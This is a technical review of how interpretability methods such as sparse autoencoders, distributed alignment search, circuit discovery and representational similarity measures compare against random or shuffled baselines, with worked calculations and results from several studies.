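With only three seeds, such tests can easily miss a real difference, so the remaining cases are not evidence of equality. One of the wins also means little, because it was against a frozen decoder on Llama that failed to train. That decoder explained none of the variance and scored exactly 0.5 on probing.

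In the editing test, trained SAEs scored 0.51 to 0.53 on the two layers other than layer 12, and the baselines scored 0.48 to 0.52. An edit with no effect would score about the same, so the small gaps between trained SAEs and baselines may only mean that the test didn't work on those layers. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, therefore treats layer 12 as the informative comparison. On that layer, the trained SAE scored 0.22 above the no-effect level and the frozen decoder only 0.05 above it.

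That leaves the soft-frozen decoder as the only baseline that comes close to matching trained SAEs on editing, and it is barely a null model. A direction d with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start r has the form

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is a unit vector at right angles to r. Training can choose u freely. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random start is almost at right angles to any given feature, so training can point u at the feature and give d a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with it. The best of 73,728 random directions would typically reach only about 0.09.

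Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability that any latent can reach a given feature exactly is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This is correct, but a latent that reaches a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature can still be very useful. Their stronger evidence comes from raising the minimum cosine similarity in the constraint to 0.95. A latent can then reach only about 0.31 with the feature, yet the SAE still scored 0.68 on editing and 0.64 on probing. An SAE evidently doesn't need accurate directions to score this well on these benchmarks, though it may need partly learned ones.

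The team chose this baseline because they suspected that ordinary SAEs hardly move from their random start either. After 5 percent of its training, a JumpReLU SAE already explained 80 percent of the variance, against 86 percent at the end, and most of its directions had barely changed. Other SAEs move much further. In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) trained TopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with only 12 million tokens, and the unrestricted decoder still ended with a median cosine similarity of 0.23 to its start.

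Korznikov and colleagues have since softened their conclusion. In the first abstract, they wrote that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In the abstract listed for ICML 2026, they conclude only that current metrics cannot establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The evidence supports the second claim much better than the first.

### Why random directions score well

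A large dictionary gives an SAE many random directions to choose from. Picking 160 random directions blindly in 2,304 dimensions would explain about 7 percent of an activation's squared length. An SAE can instead use the 160 that fit best out of 73,728. Let c_i be the cosine similarity between the activation and the i-th of these directions, and let S be the sum of the c_i². If the SAE weights each direction by its c_i and scales the total to fit, the copy explains a share of roughly

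S / (1 + S)

For activations that vary equally in all dimensions, the best 160 directions have an average c_i² of about 0.0043, which makes S about 0.69. The copy then explains about 41 percent, close to the 43 percent that the frozen decoder achieved with evenly drawn directions. Real activations vary much more in some dimensions than in others, so the agreement is partly luck, but the calculation shows how much selection alone can explain.

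Sparse probing is even more selective, since it uses the best latent in the whole dictionary for each concept. Suppose activations vary equally in 100 dimensions and hardly at all in the rest, and the ideal direction separates favorable from unfavorable reviews with 93 percent accuracy. A typical random direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.1 with the ideal one and reaches about 56 percent accuracy. The best of 73,728 random directions has a cosine similarity of about 0.41 and reaches about 73 percent. If the activations varied equally in all 2,304 dimensions, the best would reach only 55 percent. A huge random dictionary can therefore track almost any concept moderately well if the activations vary mostly in a few dimensions.

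This explanation applies to SAEs with a random encoder. A probe uses only the latents' activations, which the encoder determines, so the SAE with a frozen decoder scored 0.69 using a trained encoder. Chanin demonstrated the point on one of the Gemma Scope SAEs, which Google released for Gemma 2. Chanin shuffled the decoder's directions among the latents in one copy and made all the weights random in another, with a threshold that kept about as many latents active as in the original.

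| Measure | Original | Decoder shuffled | All weights random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing with five latents | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Shuffling the decoder ruined editing but left the probing and auto-interpretability scores unchanged, so those two scores provide no direct evidence about an SAE's decoder directions. The editing scores fell below 0.5 because a scrambled copy also destroys facts that the edit should leave alone.

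The original SAE scores better than the fully random one on all three measures, so training does improve the scores, but an SAE can get much of the score with only one of its halves trained. Chanin also warns that a reader could mistake the random SAE's 0.74 on probing for a weak but meaningful result.

An SAE can score higher on some measures when part of it is random. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) counts the latents that have a noticeable effect on a model's output. The trained SAE had 328 such latents. Replacing its decoder with random directions lowered the count to 225, but replacing its encoder with a random one raised it to 3,040, because a random encoder activates nearly every latent. A higher count therefore does not always mean a better SAE.

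### Tests that separate trained and random SAEs

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) had already used a frozen decoder as a baseline, with a different result. They studied how the small model GPT-2 completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", and tried to change the names or their order inside the model by editing only two, four or six latents. SAEs with frozen decoders did much worse at this than ordinary SAEs trained on the same kind of sentence.

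The limit on the number of edits probably matters here. Makelov and colleagues point out that editing is trivial if one can change many terms in a dense sum of random features. Their result was not a clear success for SAEs, because ordinary SAEs trained on general web text did no better than the frozen ones and often needed 32 or more edits to have a measurable effect.

Noël instead measured how much switching off one latent changes a model's predictions, relative to the size of the change in the activation. Latents from a trained SAE had 2.1 times the effect of latents from an untrained one, but only 1.19 times the effect of those from a soft-frozen one. Noël attributes most of the advantage over the untrained SAE to the encoder. A later comparison of trained and soft-frozen SAEs used two levels of restriction. The ratio was 1.36 with a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 and 1.11 with a minimum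 of 0.8, and the latter is not clearly different from 1.

Such ratios depend on details that papers seldom report. Researchers usually measure a latent at the token where it fires most strongly, but that token was the same across six versions of one SAE, trained with slightly different settings, for only 13.9 percent of latents. Dividing the effect by the size of the change can also reverse a result. The rarest latents of a Gemma Scope SAE had 0.68 times the raw effect of comparable random ones, but 1.69 times the effect per unit of change.

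*SAE-Audit* (2026), which uses SAE features to predict properties of clinical trials, tests whether a latent's name predicts when it is active. Among 162 selected latents, 46 percent of the names passed, compared with 20 percent for a random dictionary. In another set of 107, the figures were 38 and 16 percent. The random dictionary had no sparsity limit, so about half of its directions were active on each token. Part of the gap may therefore be due to this difference in sparsity, which Chanin's random SAE controlled for.

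Comparing SAEs trained with different seeds most sharply separates fully trained SAEs from those with frozen random parts. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained SAEs on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li matched each sampled latent with a similar one from another SAE, removed each from the model in turn and compared the changes in the output. A pair passed if the two changes differed by at most half the size of the first. In three settings, 12, 41 and 70 percent of the 2,560 pairs passed. When the second SAE had a frozen random decoder, none of 3,200 pairs passed in any setting.

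A frozen decoder has almost no chance of passing this test. Even if two latents fire on the same inputs, the changes they make at the edited layer can meet Li's limit only if their directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.87. The best match among 6,144 random directions in DINOv2's 768 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.13. The rate among trained SAEs is therefore more informative than the frozen decoder's zero, and it shows that in two of the three settings most latents had no working counterpart in the other SAE.

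A soft-frozen decoder would probably fail Li's test too. If two such SAEs start from unrelated random directions and each turns a latent as far as it can toward the same feature, the two latents have a cosine similarity of only about 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6). So the test could separate trained SAEs from the one baseline that matched them on causal editing.

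## Algorithms and circuits found in random networks

Probes and sparse autoencoders can find information that a network never uses. To test whether a network runs a proposed algorithm, researchers change its activations partway through a calculation and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. This is better evidence than a correlation, but it still needs a null model, because a flexible enough method for choosing what to change can match an algorithm almost perfectly to a language model with random weights.

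### Swapping internal states between inputs

The basic technique is activation patching. A researcher runs a network on two inputs, a base and a source, then reruns the base with some of its activations replaced by the source's. If the output changes, those activations carry information that affects the output.

Causal abstraction extends this to a whole algorithm. Suppose a network receives two pairs of items and should answer "yes" if the items match within both pairs or within neither. One algorithm can check each pair for a match and then compare the two results. The table shows what this algorithm does when the left pair's result is replaced with the one from a different input.

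| | Items | Left pair equal? | Right pair equal? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A A B C | yes | no | no |
| Source | D E F F | no | yes | no |
| Base with the source's left result | | no | no | yes |

The answer becomes "yes" even though both inputs give "no". Copying all of the source's activations would give "no", so the researcher has to find the part of the activations that holds the left result and swap only that. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if its variables correspond to parts of the network's state and every allowed intervention has the same effect on both. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures how close a network comes to this by taking the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. If both answers are equally common, guessing gives an IIA of about 50 percent.

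A variable such as the left result rarely has its own neurons. Atticus Geiger and colleagues therefore developed distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the activations. The method rotates the base and source activations, replaces some of the base's rotated numbers with the source's, and reverses the rotation before returning the activations to the network. The rotation is one kind of alignment map φ, a reversible function that separates the variables. Training adjusts the map to make the network's output agree with the algorithm's, while the network's weights stay fixed. The search optimizes the same agreement that IIA later measures, which raises a new form of the probe-capacity problem.

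### A map that does the computing

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the map to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are;
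- different inputs have different activations at every layer;
- at every layer, some activation leads to each possible answer;
- the network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a spare unit in each layer;
- the network solves the task.

The proof covers swaps whose values come from real inputs, which are the ones researchers normally use. It works because a reversible map can treat each activation separately. In the example, the map can write the left result into one number and keep everything else about the input in the others. Swapping in a different left result then creates a combination that no real input produces. The map can send this combination back to an activation from which the rest of the network outputs "yes". A suitable activation is always available, because there are only countably many swaps and uncountably many activations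 that lead to each answer. The map therefore determines the answer, and the network only has to convert the chosen activation into an output.

The theorem doesn't cover untrained networks because they fail its last condition, so Sutter and colleagues tested them experimentally. Their first network had three hidden layers of 16 units and took four items of four numbers each as input. After training, it solved the equality task more than 99 percent of the time. They compared three kinds of map: an identity map, which swaps individual neurons; a linear map, which is essentially a rotation; and a non-linear map, which is a small reversible neural network.

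On the trained network, the identity map generally did worst. With linear maps, the match to the two-equalities algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, as Geiger and colleagues had also found. With non-linear maps, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was close to perfect in every layer, so the drop with linear maps does not by itself show that the network stops keeping the two results separate in the third layer. On the first layer of an untrained network, the best non-linear maps scored above 80 percent. As training went on, simpler maps gradually caught up.

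An untrained network can score this well partly because IIA counts only runs with a swap. A map can give slightly different codes even to two equal pairs, so nearly every swap creates a new combination, and the map can determine the answer for it. The network's failure on ordinary inputs then hardly affects the score.

A low score can result from the limits of the map rather than the absence of the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues also tested an algorithm that stores the first item unchanged and does all the comparing afterward. No kind of map scored much above 50 percent, although the theorem implies that a perfect one exists. The non-linear map scored over 99 percent on its training set when that set contained 1,000 swaps, but no more than 55 percent when it contained 1.28 million. The researchers conclude that the map lacked the capacity for such a complicated function.

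They then tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million weights on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks whether the person giving is the first or second one named, then outputs the other name. Only the two larger models learned the task. Yet non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size, and matched it less well to the two smaller models after training.

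The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at about step 3,000. An eight-layer non-linear map had near-perfect IIA before the first step and throughout training, so its score did not show when the model learned the task. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later. Linear maps came close to perfect IIA only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

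### Linear maps on random weights

Restricting the map to rotations removes most of its power to compute. If P is the projection onto the directions being swapped, b is the base's activation and s is the source's, the result of the swap is

b + P(s − b)

A rotation can move existing information from one set of directions to another, but it can't compute whether two items are equal. Whether a random network fails therefore depends on what its activations already contain.

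*Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search*, a 2026 post on a personal website, tests the method on BERT, using the randomization method that Adebayo and colleagues had applied to saliency maps. The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "she owns a poodle" implies "she owns a dog", but "she owns no dog" implies "she owns no poodle". The proposed algorithm has one variable for negation and one for the relation between the two nouns. After fine-tuning, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 0.87, 0.89 and 0.95 with three seeds. With fully random weights, it was between 0.36 and 0.39, depending on how many dimensions the method could swap.

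The post also randomizes the best-scoring model, starting at the output and working down. The swaps take place at layer 9, with layers numbered from 0 to 11.

| Randomized parts | Score on the task | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.999 | 0.952 |
| Output classifier | 0.760 | 0.947 |
| Classifier and layer 11 | 0.333 | 0.682 |
| Classifier and layers 10–11 | 0.333 | 0.699 |
| Classifier and layers 9–11 | 0.333 | 0.551 |
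| Classifier and layers 8–11 | 0.333 | 0.517 |
| Classifier and layers 7–11 | 0.333 | 0.350 |
| Everything | 0.333 | 0.339 |

The post describes the random network's IIA as below chance, which it puts at 0.50. But the task score is an F1 score, apparently averaged over the two answers. On that scale, a network that always gives the same answer scores 0.333 if each answer is right half the time. The lowest IIA values are so close to 0.333 that they are probably F1 scores too. If so, the random BERT mostly gave one answer whatever the swap, which makes it a weak baseline.

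The partly random networks are harder nulls to beat. With the classifier and the top two layers randomized, the model could no longer do the task, yet IIA was still 0.70. The lower layers kept trained information about negation and the nouns, and the rotation could pass it through the random layers. An IIA of 0.70 therefore doesn't show that a network carries out the algorithm. Rotations could not fit everything, though. On the fully trained BERT, IIA was 0.507 with shuffled target answers and 0.503 with two variables assigned at random.

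Sutter and colleagues' results for linear maps on Pythia support the same conclusion. But the restriction can be less effective when the layer is wide. According to the post, Geiger and colleagues found that IIA on an untrained equality network rose to 0.64 when the hidden layer was 256 times as wide as the input. A wide random layer computes many arbitrary functions of its input, and some will happen to be related to whether two items are equal. A researcher who restricts the map to rotations should therefore still test it on an untrained network of the same width.

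Some independent evidence favors linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a variable that a pretrained large language model encodes non-linearly and uses causally. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have such encodings, so the restriction to linear maps remains an assumption about how networks store information. Where that assumption is wrong, the search will miss a real algorithm.

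### Spurious features in trained models

A linear map that fails on random weights can still find an algorithm in a trained model that the model doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a rule that no English speaker follows, in which "the man next to the counter" takes "is" and "the woman next to the counter" takes "are". The example adds a neuron to a model that uses English verbs correctly. The neuron's value is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one, and it has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything.

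Suppose we now choose a direction halfway between this gender neuron and the direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. Suppose also that the two sentences differ by 2 on the neuron and by 0 on the verb direction. Swapping along the halfway direction changes both by 1. If a change of 1 is enough to turn "is" into "are", the subject's gender now seems to control the verb, but only because the map has connected two directions that are separate in the model.

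A trained model already contains many directions that separate inputs and others that steer outputs, so the extra neuron isn't necessary. Using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, Sutter, Yao and colleagues report such false features, which they call parasite features, in pretrained models for verb agreement and two-digit addition. The map depends on steering directions that the model learned, so an untrained network is the wrong null for this error. A better control is to test a rule that the model plainly doesn't follow, like the one about gender and verbs. The two wrong targets in the BERT post were random, so they didn't test for this error.

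The dispute is partly about what an explanation is for. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues had earlier described a related illusion, where a swap works by activating a pathway that is dormant on ordinary inputs. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that using such a pathway is not necessarily a fault, since a researcher can still use the explanation to predict what the intervention will do and to control the model. That is a fair defense of interventions as a means of control, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know how the model reaches its answers when nobody intervenes.

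### New inputs and richer interventions

Another reply is to require the map to work on inputs unlike its training data. In the main Pythia experiments, the test sentences were new, but the names in them also appeared in the map's training data. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, even complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-weight model. On the trained model, non-linear maps still matched the algorithm perfectly, and linear ones did reasonably well. The untrained model's perfect score in the main experiments had evidently depended on names the map had already seen.

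This is the clearest case of a random network failing a test that a trained one passes with the same flexible map. But the result depends on how the new inputs differ from the old ones. In the equality task, the items were random vectors, so almost every test input was new, and non-linear maps still scored above 80 percent on an untrained network. A general way of comparing vectors works for new vectors from the same range, but a code learned for particular names does not carry over to other names. Researchers therefore need to hold out whatever the map could have memorized.

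A stricter test would require the match to also hold under interventions that no real input could produce. The proof relies on there being countably many swaps, so it doesn't extend to interventions that set variables to arbitrary values. The theorem already covers swapping more variables at once and chaining swaps together, so neither would make the test strict enough. The experiments on untrained networks used only values from real inputs, so they don't show whether a random network would fail the stricter test.

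### Circuits compared with random circuits

Other researchers look for a circuit without starting from an algorithm. A circuit is a small part of the network that does a task by itself. In a transformer, its components are usually attention heads, which move information between words, and the layers that process each word separately. The connections between these components are the circuit's edges.

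To run a circuit alone, a researcher patches every edge outside it with activations from a different input. For example, a circuit in GPT-2 might be tested on the sentence "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", which the model continues with a number above 73. The researcher runs the model on the same sentence with 1901 in place of 1973 and uses the saved activations for all the edges outside the circuit, so those edges carry no information about 73. If the model still prefers years after 73, the circuit is enough for the task.

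Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual claims about circuits into statistical tests. They applied them to four published circuits and two that software had built into small transformers, so that the right answer was known. Three tests describe an ideal circuit:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should outscore each other about equally often.
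- Independence: with the circuit removed, the rest of the model's scores should be unrelated to the full model's. A permutation test checks this.
- Minimality: removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built-in circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | fail | pass | pass |
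| Docstring (naming the next variable in Python documentation) | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object (the task with two names) | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than (the task with years) | fail | fail | fail |

A pass means only that the test did not find a departure from the ideal, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss one. The failures are more informative. Removing about half of the greater-than circuit's edges, or a fifth of the indirect-object circuit's, did not much change how well the circuit reproduced the model.

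A circuit can fall short of the ideal and still be far better than a random part of the model. To test whether published circuits beat random ones, Shi and colleagues built 100 random circuits by adding random paths from input to output until each reached a given size. A published circuit passed if its chance of reproducing the model better than a random circuit was significantly above 90 percent, which required beating at least 96 of the 100. The induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits that contained 30 percent of the model, and the indirect-object and greater-than circuits beat random circuits that contained 90 percent. These random circuits were larger than the published ones, so size can't explain the result.

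The results from removing the circuits were less clear. Removing any of the four did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model, removing the docstring circuit no longer did clearly more damage than removing a random one. For the two GPT-2 tasks, patching the whole model with activations from the altered sentence did less damage than patching the circuit alone. This did not happen when the team set the activations to zero, so the damage depends partly on what replaces the original activations.

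These random circuits come from the same trained model as the published circuit. Comparing them with it tests whether the published edges are special within that model, but not whether the search for circuits would find something equally convincing in an untrained network. Researchers could test this by searching an untrained network for the part that best reproduces the network's meaningless outputs.

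### Many explanations for one network

A circuit can outperform random circuits without being the only good explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits in it that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways, for a total of 45,543 interpretations. When they started from two candidate algorithms instead, they found 159 ways to map them onto the network with perfect IIA. The evidence doesn't single out one explanation, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability.

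The activations of a neuron in another XOR network fit two interpretations. Its activation was highest when both inputs were false, lower when one was true and lowest when both were true. The neuron computes "not both" if the cutoff for counting an activation as true is low, and "neither" if the cutoff is higher.

Some of these explanations differ less than the counts suggest. For the same network, four of 56 possible formulas had perfect placements. One combines "not both" with "at least one", and another uses "both" and "neither" before a final negation. These two use the same neurons with true and false exchanged, so they hardly count as different algorithms. Other differences are real, since two neurons in the first layer could play the same part. If one were removed, the other might still play that part, so removing a single circuit might not disable the behavior.

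The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers went from two units to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, though not significantly beyond four gates. This might also limit the number in large models, which perform many tasks. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

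Méloux and colleagues also found several explanations in untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate, but did not report how many. Sutter and colleagues' untrained models, by contrast, could not do the task at all. A random network that really computes a gate must do so somehow, so finding an algorithm in it isn't necessarily a false positive. But the result shows that training is not what makes the explanations ambiguous. Choosing the circuit with the fewest parts did not resolve the ambiguity in these experiments, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an otherwise different explanation. They suggest either using stricter criteria that also account for the parts of the network an explanation leaves out, or stating openly that the goal is only to predict and control the network.

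## Shared geometry between models and among concepts, tested by shuffling

Some researchers study the geometry of what networks represent, such as which inputs lie close together in activation space and the angles between concepts. One claim is that separately trained models come to represent the world with the same geometry. Another is that related concepts inside a language model sit at right angles and form regular shapes. Both claims became narrower after researchers repeated the measurements on shuffled data.

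### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as neural networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. Much of the evidence came from 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. Huh and colleagues gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, and found that the two sets of activations were more alike when the language model was better at predicting text.

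Similarity measures compare the relations among items within each model. They can't compare two models' activations number by number, because the models may have different widths and their dimensions don't correspond.

Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a global measure, which uses every pair of items. Stack one model's activations for n items as the rows of a matrix X, after subtracting the average, and do the same for the other model to get Y. The tables K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ then hold the dot product of every item with every other. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables:

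CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²)

It equals 1 if the tables match up to an overall scale, and rotating either model's activations doesn't change it.

Mutual k-nearest neighbors (mKNN) is a local measure. For each item, it lists the k closest items in each model (k is usually ten) and takes the share that appear on both lists. If a picture of a bridge and its caption have three of their ten neighbors in common, that item scores 0.3. The final score is the average over all items.

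### Why unrelated models can look alike

Suppose two models gave every item a random vector. In a space with many dimensions, each vector would be nearly at right angles to all the others, so its dot product with itself would be far larger than its dot product with anything else. Both tables would have large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, and CKA would rate them as similar. For normally distributed vectors with d dimensions, the expected score is about

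d / (n + d)

With 1,024 items, the baseline CKA score is 0.5 for vectors of width 1,024 and 0.8 for vectors of width 4,096. Real activations vary mostly in fewer directions, which lowers the baseline, but it still rises with width. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, measured this on pairs of vision models that differed in width. With the number of images fixed, the score that shuffled pairs could reach by chance correlated at 0.88 with the models' combined width. They also proved that width inflates CKA when two models have some real similarity. With a fixed sample size, the measured score approaches 1 as the models get wider, whatever their true similarity.

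More capable models tend to be wider, so this effect alone could produce an upward trend. It barely affects mKNN, whose expected score for unrelated models is k/(n − 1), or about 1 percent here, regardless of width.

Depth also biases the score upward. Nobody knows in advance which layer of a vision model corresponds to which layer of a language model, so researchers usually compare all pairs of layers and report the best score. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and models with 24 and 32 layers give 768. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the best of 144 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 768 about 3.2. Neighboring layers have similar activations, so the real difference is smaller, but comparing deeper models still makes a high score more likely by chance.

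### Scores after shuffling

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both biases with a permutation test. They shuffled which caption went with which picture, applied the same shuffle to every layer, recomputed all the layer pairs and again kept the best score. They repeated this up to 500 times and took as the threshold τ the value that only 5 percent of the scores exceeded. The calibrated score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

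where s is the real score, and anything below the threshold counts as zero. A raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17. The layer selection has to be part of each shuffle. When the team calibrated every layer pair separately and then chose the best, the scores of unrelated models still rose with depth.

They applied the method to all 204 pairings of 12 language models with 17 vision models, using the same 1,024 pictures and captions. The table shows how strongly each similarity score correlated with the language model's ability.

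| Measure | Raw score | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a correction for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (how well one model's points can be rotated onto the other's; 48 pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, 10 neighbors | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, 100 neighbors | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The global trend largely disappeared, while the trend in shared neighbors stayed almost the same. How much of the global trend remained depends on the measure, since two versions of CKA ended at 0.45 and −0.01 on the same models. All 204 pairs still scored significantly above the shuffled data on both global and local measures. The vision and language models therefore share some global structure, but there is little sign that they share more of it as they improve.

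Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which items are neighbors. They add that models do not converge on how far apart those neighbors are, based on a version of CKA that gives weight only to very close items. Its raw scores were near 1, but its calibrated scores were about zero. However, when a measure ignores nearly all pairs of items, both similarity tables are almost empty off the diagonal, so the test may have had little to detect.

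### Neighbors, trees and distances

You, Jang and colleagues (2026) objected in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison changes two things at once. Nearest-neighbor measures are local and depend only on which items are close, while CKA is global and also depends on the sizes of the dot products. To separate the two differences, they needed a global measure that ignores distances.

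They used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the items. For 1,024 items, the tree has 1,023 links, and the score is the fraction of links that two models' trees share. After calibration by the same shuffling method, all 204 pairs were significant. The score generally rose with model size, as mKNN did. You and colleagues conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighborhoods, so the Aristotelian hypothesis would be true but too narrow.

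The tree scores may reflect global structure less than they appear to. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbor. In the vision and language models it studied, these nearest-neighbor links made up about 88 percent of the links the trees shared. That would explain why You and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.968 between the tree scores and mKNN. Scoring only the remaining links would be a better test of global agreement.

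The two teams agree more closely about distances. You and colleagues kept the shared links and gave each one a weight according to how well the two models agreed on its length:

w = exp(−|log D_X − log D_Y| / τ)

D_X and D_Y are the link's lengths in the two models, each divided by a typical large distance in that model. τ is a tolerance, unrelated to the threshold above. If the lengths differ by 10 percent, the link counts for 0.91 at a tolerance of 1, 0.39 at 0.1 and almost nothing at 0.01. At these tolerances, the average neighbor score fell to 85.6, 39.2 and 5.8 percent of its original value, and the tree score fell by almost the same proportions.

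A stricter rule necessarily lowers the scores, so the drop alone is not evidence about convergence. The team therefore also measured whether larger models within a family still scored higher. The table gives the average rank correlation between model size and calibrated score.

| | No distance rule | Tolerance 1 | Tolerance 0.1 | Tolerance 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model size, neighbors | 0.913 | 0.735 | 0.376 | 0.293 |
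| Language model size, tree | 0.770 | 0.645 | 0.388 | 0.128 |
| Vision model size, neighbors | 0.755 | 0.775 | 0.707 | 0.363 |
| Vision model size, tree | 0.889 | 0.850 | 0.722 | −0.174 |

At the strictest tolerance, only nearly exact matches count. These are rare and partly due to luck, so noise alone could flatten the trend. The column for 0.1 is more informative, and there the trend with language model size had fallen by half or more, but most of the trend with vision model size remained. Larger vision models may therefore still be converging with language models on rough distances.

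### Larger samples and better captions

Shuffling can't correct for a sample that is too small or too easy. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeated the mKNN comparison with a million pictures and captions, and found a much weaker tendency for better language models to align more closely with vision models. Among 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbors may share only its broad topic. Among a million, many items share that topic, so a high score requires the models' neighbors to match on finer details.

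*Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) reports that language models differ in how consistently they represent different captions of the same scene, and that this consistency changes with model size. CKA mixes this consistency with the actual agreement between models, so a trend in CKA could come from language models reading captions more consistently, and shuffling the pairs would not remove it. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the trend continues in newer language models if the captions are clean and informative. Vision and language models were still much less similar to each other than models of the same kind were.

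Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) found in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that no linear map aligns existing vision and language representations. They trace the mismatch to the data, so they expect it to persist however large the models become.

The best-supported part of the Platonic hypothesis is that better models have more similar sets of nearest neighbors, at least in samples of about a thousand items. These results give little support to the stronger idea that all capable models are approaching one representation. Shuffling also tests only whether two models' activations are related at all. Running the same comparison on untrained models would show how much of the similarity comes from training.

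### Right angles between concepts

A language model has one vector, called an unembedding vector, for each token in its vocabulary. In its last step, the model scores each possible next token by the dot product of that token's vector with the final activation. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) looked for concepts among these vectors in Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B.

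They first whitened the vectors, subtracting the average and rescaling the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. They then took 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, and estimated a vector for each category from its words.

Their theory starts from the requirement that adding the concept vector for "animal" to an activation should make animal words more likely without changing the odds of a mammal against a bird. It follows that the "animal" vector is at right angles to the difference between "bird" and "mammal", and to the step from "animal" to "mammal". Categories at the same level, such as mammals, birds, reptiles and fish, should form the corners of a simplex, the general form of a triangle or tetrahedron. Measurements in both models largely agreed with the theory.

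But right angles are common in high-dimensional spaces. Take two random directions in d dimensions and turn the space so that one of them lies along the first axis. The cosine of the angle between them is then the first coordinate of the other. The squares of its d coordinates add up to 1, and all are equally large on average, so the squared cosine averages 1/d. A typical cosine is therefore about

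1/√d

The cosine between two random vectors typically has a magnitude of about 0.022 in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions and 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions, which puts the vectors about one degree from a right angle. Among the roughly 457,000 pairs that 957 random vectors would form, the pair furthest from a right angle would typically have a cosine of only about 0.11 in Gemma's space. Simplices are just as common, since any four points that don't lie in one plane are the corners of a tetrahedron.

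### Feelings and nonsense

*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ran Park and colleagues' code on concepts that should not fit the theory. One set contained emotions. Joy and sadness were expected to point in opposite directions, but the plot seemed to show them at a right angle. Another set contained five meaningless categories of about a hundred unrelated words each, including one that began with "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". These categories also produced right angles and simplices.

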